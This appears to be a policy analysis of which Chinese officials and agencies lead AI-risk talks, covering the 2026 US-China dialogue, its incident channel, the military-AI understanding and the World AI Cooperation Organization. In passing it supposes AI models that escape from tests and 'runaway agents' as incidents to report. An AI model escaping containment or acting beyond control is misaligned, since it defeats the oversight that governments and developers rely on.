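China has sent a different kind of official to each major meeting on AI risk.

| Meeting | Who led for China | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Wu Zhaohui, a MOST vice-minister and former AI scientist | A British summit on frontier AI safety |
| Geneva, May 2024 | The foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania | Talks with the US National Security Council and State Department |
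| Paris, February 2025 | Zhang Guoqing, the vice-premier who oversees MIIT | A summit with a broader agenda than safety |
| New York, September 2026 | He Lifeng | Trade talks with the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent |

Zhang, a Politburo member, led China's delegation in Paris. China's official announcement at the time presented Zhang as Xi Jinping's special representative, and Sheehan also names Zhang, but the Asia Society says a MOST vice-minister represented China. A vice-minister may have travelled with Zhang. Sheehan adds that Chinese leaders thought their invitation to Britain had come at the last minute, while France invited them early and at leader level, which may help explain why China sent someone more senior to Paris.

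The Geneva delegation was the broadest, with officials from the foreign ministry, MOST, the NDRC, the CAC, MIIT and the Central Foreign Affairs Commission, the Party body for foreign policy. The meeting led to no major agreement, and Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* describes it as more like "setting up the table". In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. In mid-2026 the Asia Society still called this the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries.

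The Geneva talks lapsed when the US administration changed. The Asia Society blames the use of generalist diplomats, who had neither technical capacity nor authority over frontier models. That explanation is only partly convincing when applied to the Chinese side, because the CAC attended and can suspend a public AI service.

The list of meetings suggests that China chooses its lead representative largely to match the host or the other side. The vice-premier for trade meets a finance minister, while a scientist leads the delegation to a safety summit. This is normal diplomacy, so leading one delegation is weak evidence of being responsible for AI risk at home.

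### The 2026 talks with the United States

In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) pointed out that by September 2026 China and the United States had gone more than two years without an official AI dialogue. Xiao is deputy director of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy.

#### May: an agreement to talk

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in mid-May. On 19 May, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said they had agreed on a dialogue on AI between the two governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Washington issued no matching statement, but Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* quotes Bessent describing a plan to "set up a protocol" on best practices for keeping AI models away from non-state actors. Guo's statement did not mention this aim.

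Sheehan heard that Liao Min, a vice-minister of finance, had taken part in talks with Bessent to set up the dialogue. The finance ministry has little to do with AI policy, but it is the US Treasury's natural counterpart.

#### September: a dialogue and an incident channel

He Lifeng met Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, in New York on 20 September. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) mentions AI in one sentence at the end of a report on trade. The American accounts give more detail. Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026) reports that Bessent proposed a system for the two governments to alert each other to AI incidents, and that the two sides kept chip export controls off the agenda. The Hong Kong Economic Journal reported that Bessent wanted the two governments to agree on the main risks,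 including runaway agents and non-state actors.

Four days later, China's commerce ministry called the meeting the first AI dialogue under the two countries' economic and trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The meeting was the first only within that mechanism, since the Geneva talks had taken place in 2024.

Xi was in Washington from 23 to 25 September, and both governments then published what they had agreed. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), a news report, quotes the two texts, which match closely except on two points. The White House text calls the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, while the Chinese text keeps "AI". The White House expected the next exchange "by November 2026", and the Chinese side "in November 2026". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*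 (2026) reports that the governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

These texts describe the AI dialogue as a separate body, whereas the commerce ministry had placed the New York session inside the trade talks. He Lifeng and the commerce ministry will probably keep leading the dialogue if it stays in the trade mechanism, but the NDRC or the foreign ministry could take over if it becomes separate.

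#### November: the Shenzhen meeting

On 10 November, Bessent said the coming meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. According to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. This was the most relevant item for frontier safety because it would involve the Chinese bodies that test and approve models.

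Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the APEC summit. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed on minimum guardrails for AI safety but does not describe the guardrails. Trump opposed global AI rules at the summit, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep AI under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

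The next day Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans* (2026). That would go well beyond the Lima statement on nuclear weapons. But *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how the agreement would work.

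It is also unclear whether officials held the promised November round of the dialogue as a separate session. A Caixin commentary on 24 November still described it as scheduled for that month.

| Item | Published Chinese position | Published American position | Chinese body in charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI dialogue | Exchange views on risks and benefits | The same, plus Bessent's plan to compare testing practices | Not announced; He Lifeng led the New York session |
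| Incident channel | A channel for AI-related incidents | A channel for prompt warnings about serious incidents | Not announced |
| Humans in military decisions | No explanation of how it would work | Agreed, according to Bessent | Not announced; the armed forces would have to carry it out |

#### What the incident channel still lacks

Public statements do not specify who will staff the channel, the threshold for sending an alert, or what should happen after one, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Without a threshold, each side could decide that an embarrassing accident was not serious enough to mention.

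Whichever office runs the Chinese end of the channel can only pass on what it has heard, and it is unclear whether Chinese companies must report a model that escapes from a test without causing damage. The CAC and CNCERT receive most of the reports that companies do make, so the channel would work much better if that office had a direct link to them. Without one, a foreign ministry duty officer might learn of an incident from the news.

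Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, recommend a standing body modelled partly on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which American and Chinese officers meet to discuss safety at sea. They argue that such talks last when they are regular, narrow in scope and of practical use to both sides. The September agreement is reasonably narrow in scope but has no published schedule beyond November.

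### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China would rather deal with AI governance in multilateral bodies, but it is also pursuing talks with the United States. On 28 September a foreign reporter asked whether the new arrangement with Washington, which focuses on safety and alerts, meant that China was moving towards the American approach. Guo Jiakun replied that the United Nations should be the main channel, according to Sputnik's *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制* (2026). Guo also said China was willing to keep talking to the United States and, in Xinhua's Japanese account, called such talks an important way to spread AI's benefits.

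The World AI Cooperation Organization is China's largest multilateral AI project. The foreign ministry and the NDRC have promoted it together. Yicai reported that at a press conference in June 2026, the foreign minister, Wang Yi, said China was speeding up preparations for the organization, and an NDRC vice-chair, Zhou Haibing, presented China's work on AI governance.

*Guangming Daily*'s *人工智能全球治理重在行动*, a commentary published on 15 November 2026, counts 38 founding members, nine more than signed the agreement in July. China became the first country to ratify the agreement when its legislature approved it in November. The NDRC said early that month that it was working to get the organisation operating, so the organisation was apparently still more a legal framework than a working institution.

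The commentary describes the organisation's purpose as giving developing countries a formal place in AI governance and narrowing the gap between rich and poor countries. It mentions safety only in general terms, such as "beneficial, safe and fair". No public account describes the organisation as responsible for testing models, receiving incident reports or setting limits on dangerous capabilities. It might add such work later, but the United States is not a member, so even an ambitious safety programme would leave out the American developers of many of the most capable models.

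For now, the organisation is a suitable contact for governments that want training or computing capacity, but not for those worried about a dangerous model.

### Which body to approach

Sheehan and the Asia Society both advise American officials on whom to talk to, and much of their advice also applies to officials from other countries. They wrote before the September agreement, so neither covers the incident channel. The last column combines their advice with the division of work described in earlier sections.

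| Subject | Sheehan | Asia Society | A sensible first contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing | The CAC and its subordinate bodies | Expert bodies, backed by officials with authority | The CAC on requirements; Shanghai AI Laboratory or CAICT on methods |
| Chemical and biological misuse | No specific body | Perhaps the easiest early subject; no lead agency named | The foreign ministry's arms control department, with Shanghai AI Laboratory for the science |
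| Incident notification | Not covered | Not covered | The new channel for governments; CNCERT for companies and researchers |
| Long-term risk | MOST | The experts around CnAISDA | MOST to reach the leadership; the experts to discuss the research |
| Global governance | The foreign ministry and the Central Foreign Affairs Commission | The foreign ministry | The foreign ministry |

On testing, Sheehan first considers legal authority, because an idea that the CAC or TC260 accepts could become a requirement. But the CAC is a domestic, Party-centred agency with little experience of discussing technical rules with foreign officials. Sheehan therefore suggests that the CAC head a working group, and prefers the NDRC, which has ties to He Lifeng, to lead the delegation.

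The Asia Society puts more weight on the experts around CnAISDA. It points out that they have no negotiating authority, but thinks they are the most likely source of technical knowledge and trust. It hopes the talks will push China to concentrate frontier testing in a few of CnAISDA's member institutions and give those institutions more power.

The two approaches work better together. Meeting only with the Shanghai laboratory could produce a good test that no Chinese company has to use, while meeting only with the CAC might produce a requirement that nobody in the room knows how to measure.

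Sheehan and the Asia Society differ on the arms control department. Sheehan considers it a better lead than the North America department, which ran the Geneva talks. The Asia Society warns that an arms control framework may not work for testing and releasing commercial models, because so much money is at stake. Both points are reasonable, since the department would suit talks on biological weapons better than talks on when Alibaba may release a model.

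Biological misuse looks like a promising subject for talks because neither the US nor China wants other countries or terrorists to gain the means to make biological weapons. The Asia Society proposes including the US nuclear security agency's model testers, though they might have no Chinese counterparts. China could more easily staff talks on cyberattacks, but the subject would be harder to discuss because Washington accuses China of hacking American infrastructure.

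Suppose a European testing institute finds that a new Chinese open-weight model can guide a novice through making a pathogen. The institute should contact the developer first, because only the developer can quickly stop further official downloads and change its service. The institute's government could then inform China's foreign ministry through the embassy and ask it to involve the CAC. A message sent only to CnAISDA might reach the right scientists, but they could not order anyone to act.

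### Why the body that talks may be unable to deliver

The Asia Society argues that China's formal negotiators may not control the institutions that matter most. The foreign ministry lacks the rank, budget and technical capacity to direct the NDRC, the CAC, MIIT, the police or the armed forces. The commerce ministry has more leverage through export controls, but higher-ranking bodies such as the NDRC can step in in cases involving strategic technology.

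He Lifeng is in a stronger position because he is a Politburo member with direct access to the trade talks and influence in the NDRC. His influence still has large gaps, because the CAC, MIIT and the science commission answer to other leaders.

If the dialogue produced a promise to test frontier models for biological misuse before release and share serious results, the delegation led by He could agree to the text. The CAC would have to require the test, and TC260 would have to write it into a standard. A laboratory with the right scientists would need access to unreleased models. The Ministry of State Security might object to telling Washington what Chinese models can do. If any of them refused or delayed, the Standing Committee or Xi would have to settle the matter, because He could not do so alone.

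Xi's personal involvement is the best reason for optimism, because an instruction from him could get every agency on the list to cooperate. He and Trump met three times in 2026 and discussed AI each time. But leaders cannot supervise each test, and telling agencies to cooperate would not give them expertise they lack. The United States has much the same problem, since Bessent leads for Washington with a small staff at the Treasury, which has no power over model releases.

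Mistrust would make even a technical exchange difficult. Chinese researchers argue that a serious safety assessment requires access to the model. The Asia Society notes that in Washington this can sound like a request for American technology. Beijing sees the close ties between American laboratories and their government as a sign that the laboratories are becoming part of the national security state.

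Sheehan expects less from formal agreements. He thinks the most important safety measures will be domestic, and that the talks are useful mainly for explaining new risks and sharing test methods. A delegation that cannot bind the CAC could still do both, provided the CAC's technical staff attend. The names on the next Chinese delegation list will therefore be more informative than its leader's title. The Asia Society will look for Zeng Yi, and Sheehan will look for officials from the Party commissions.
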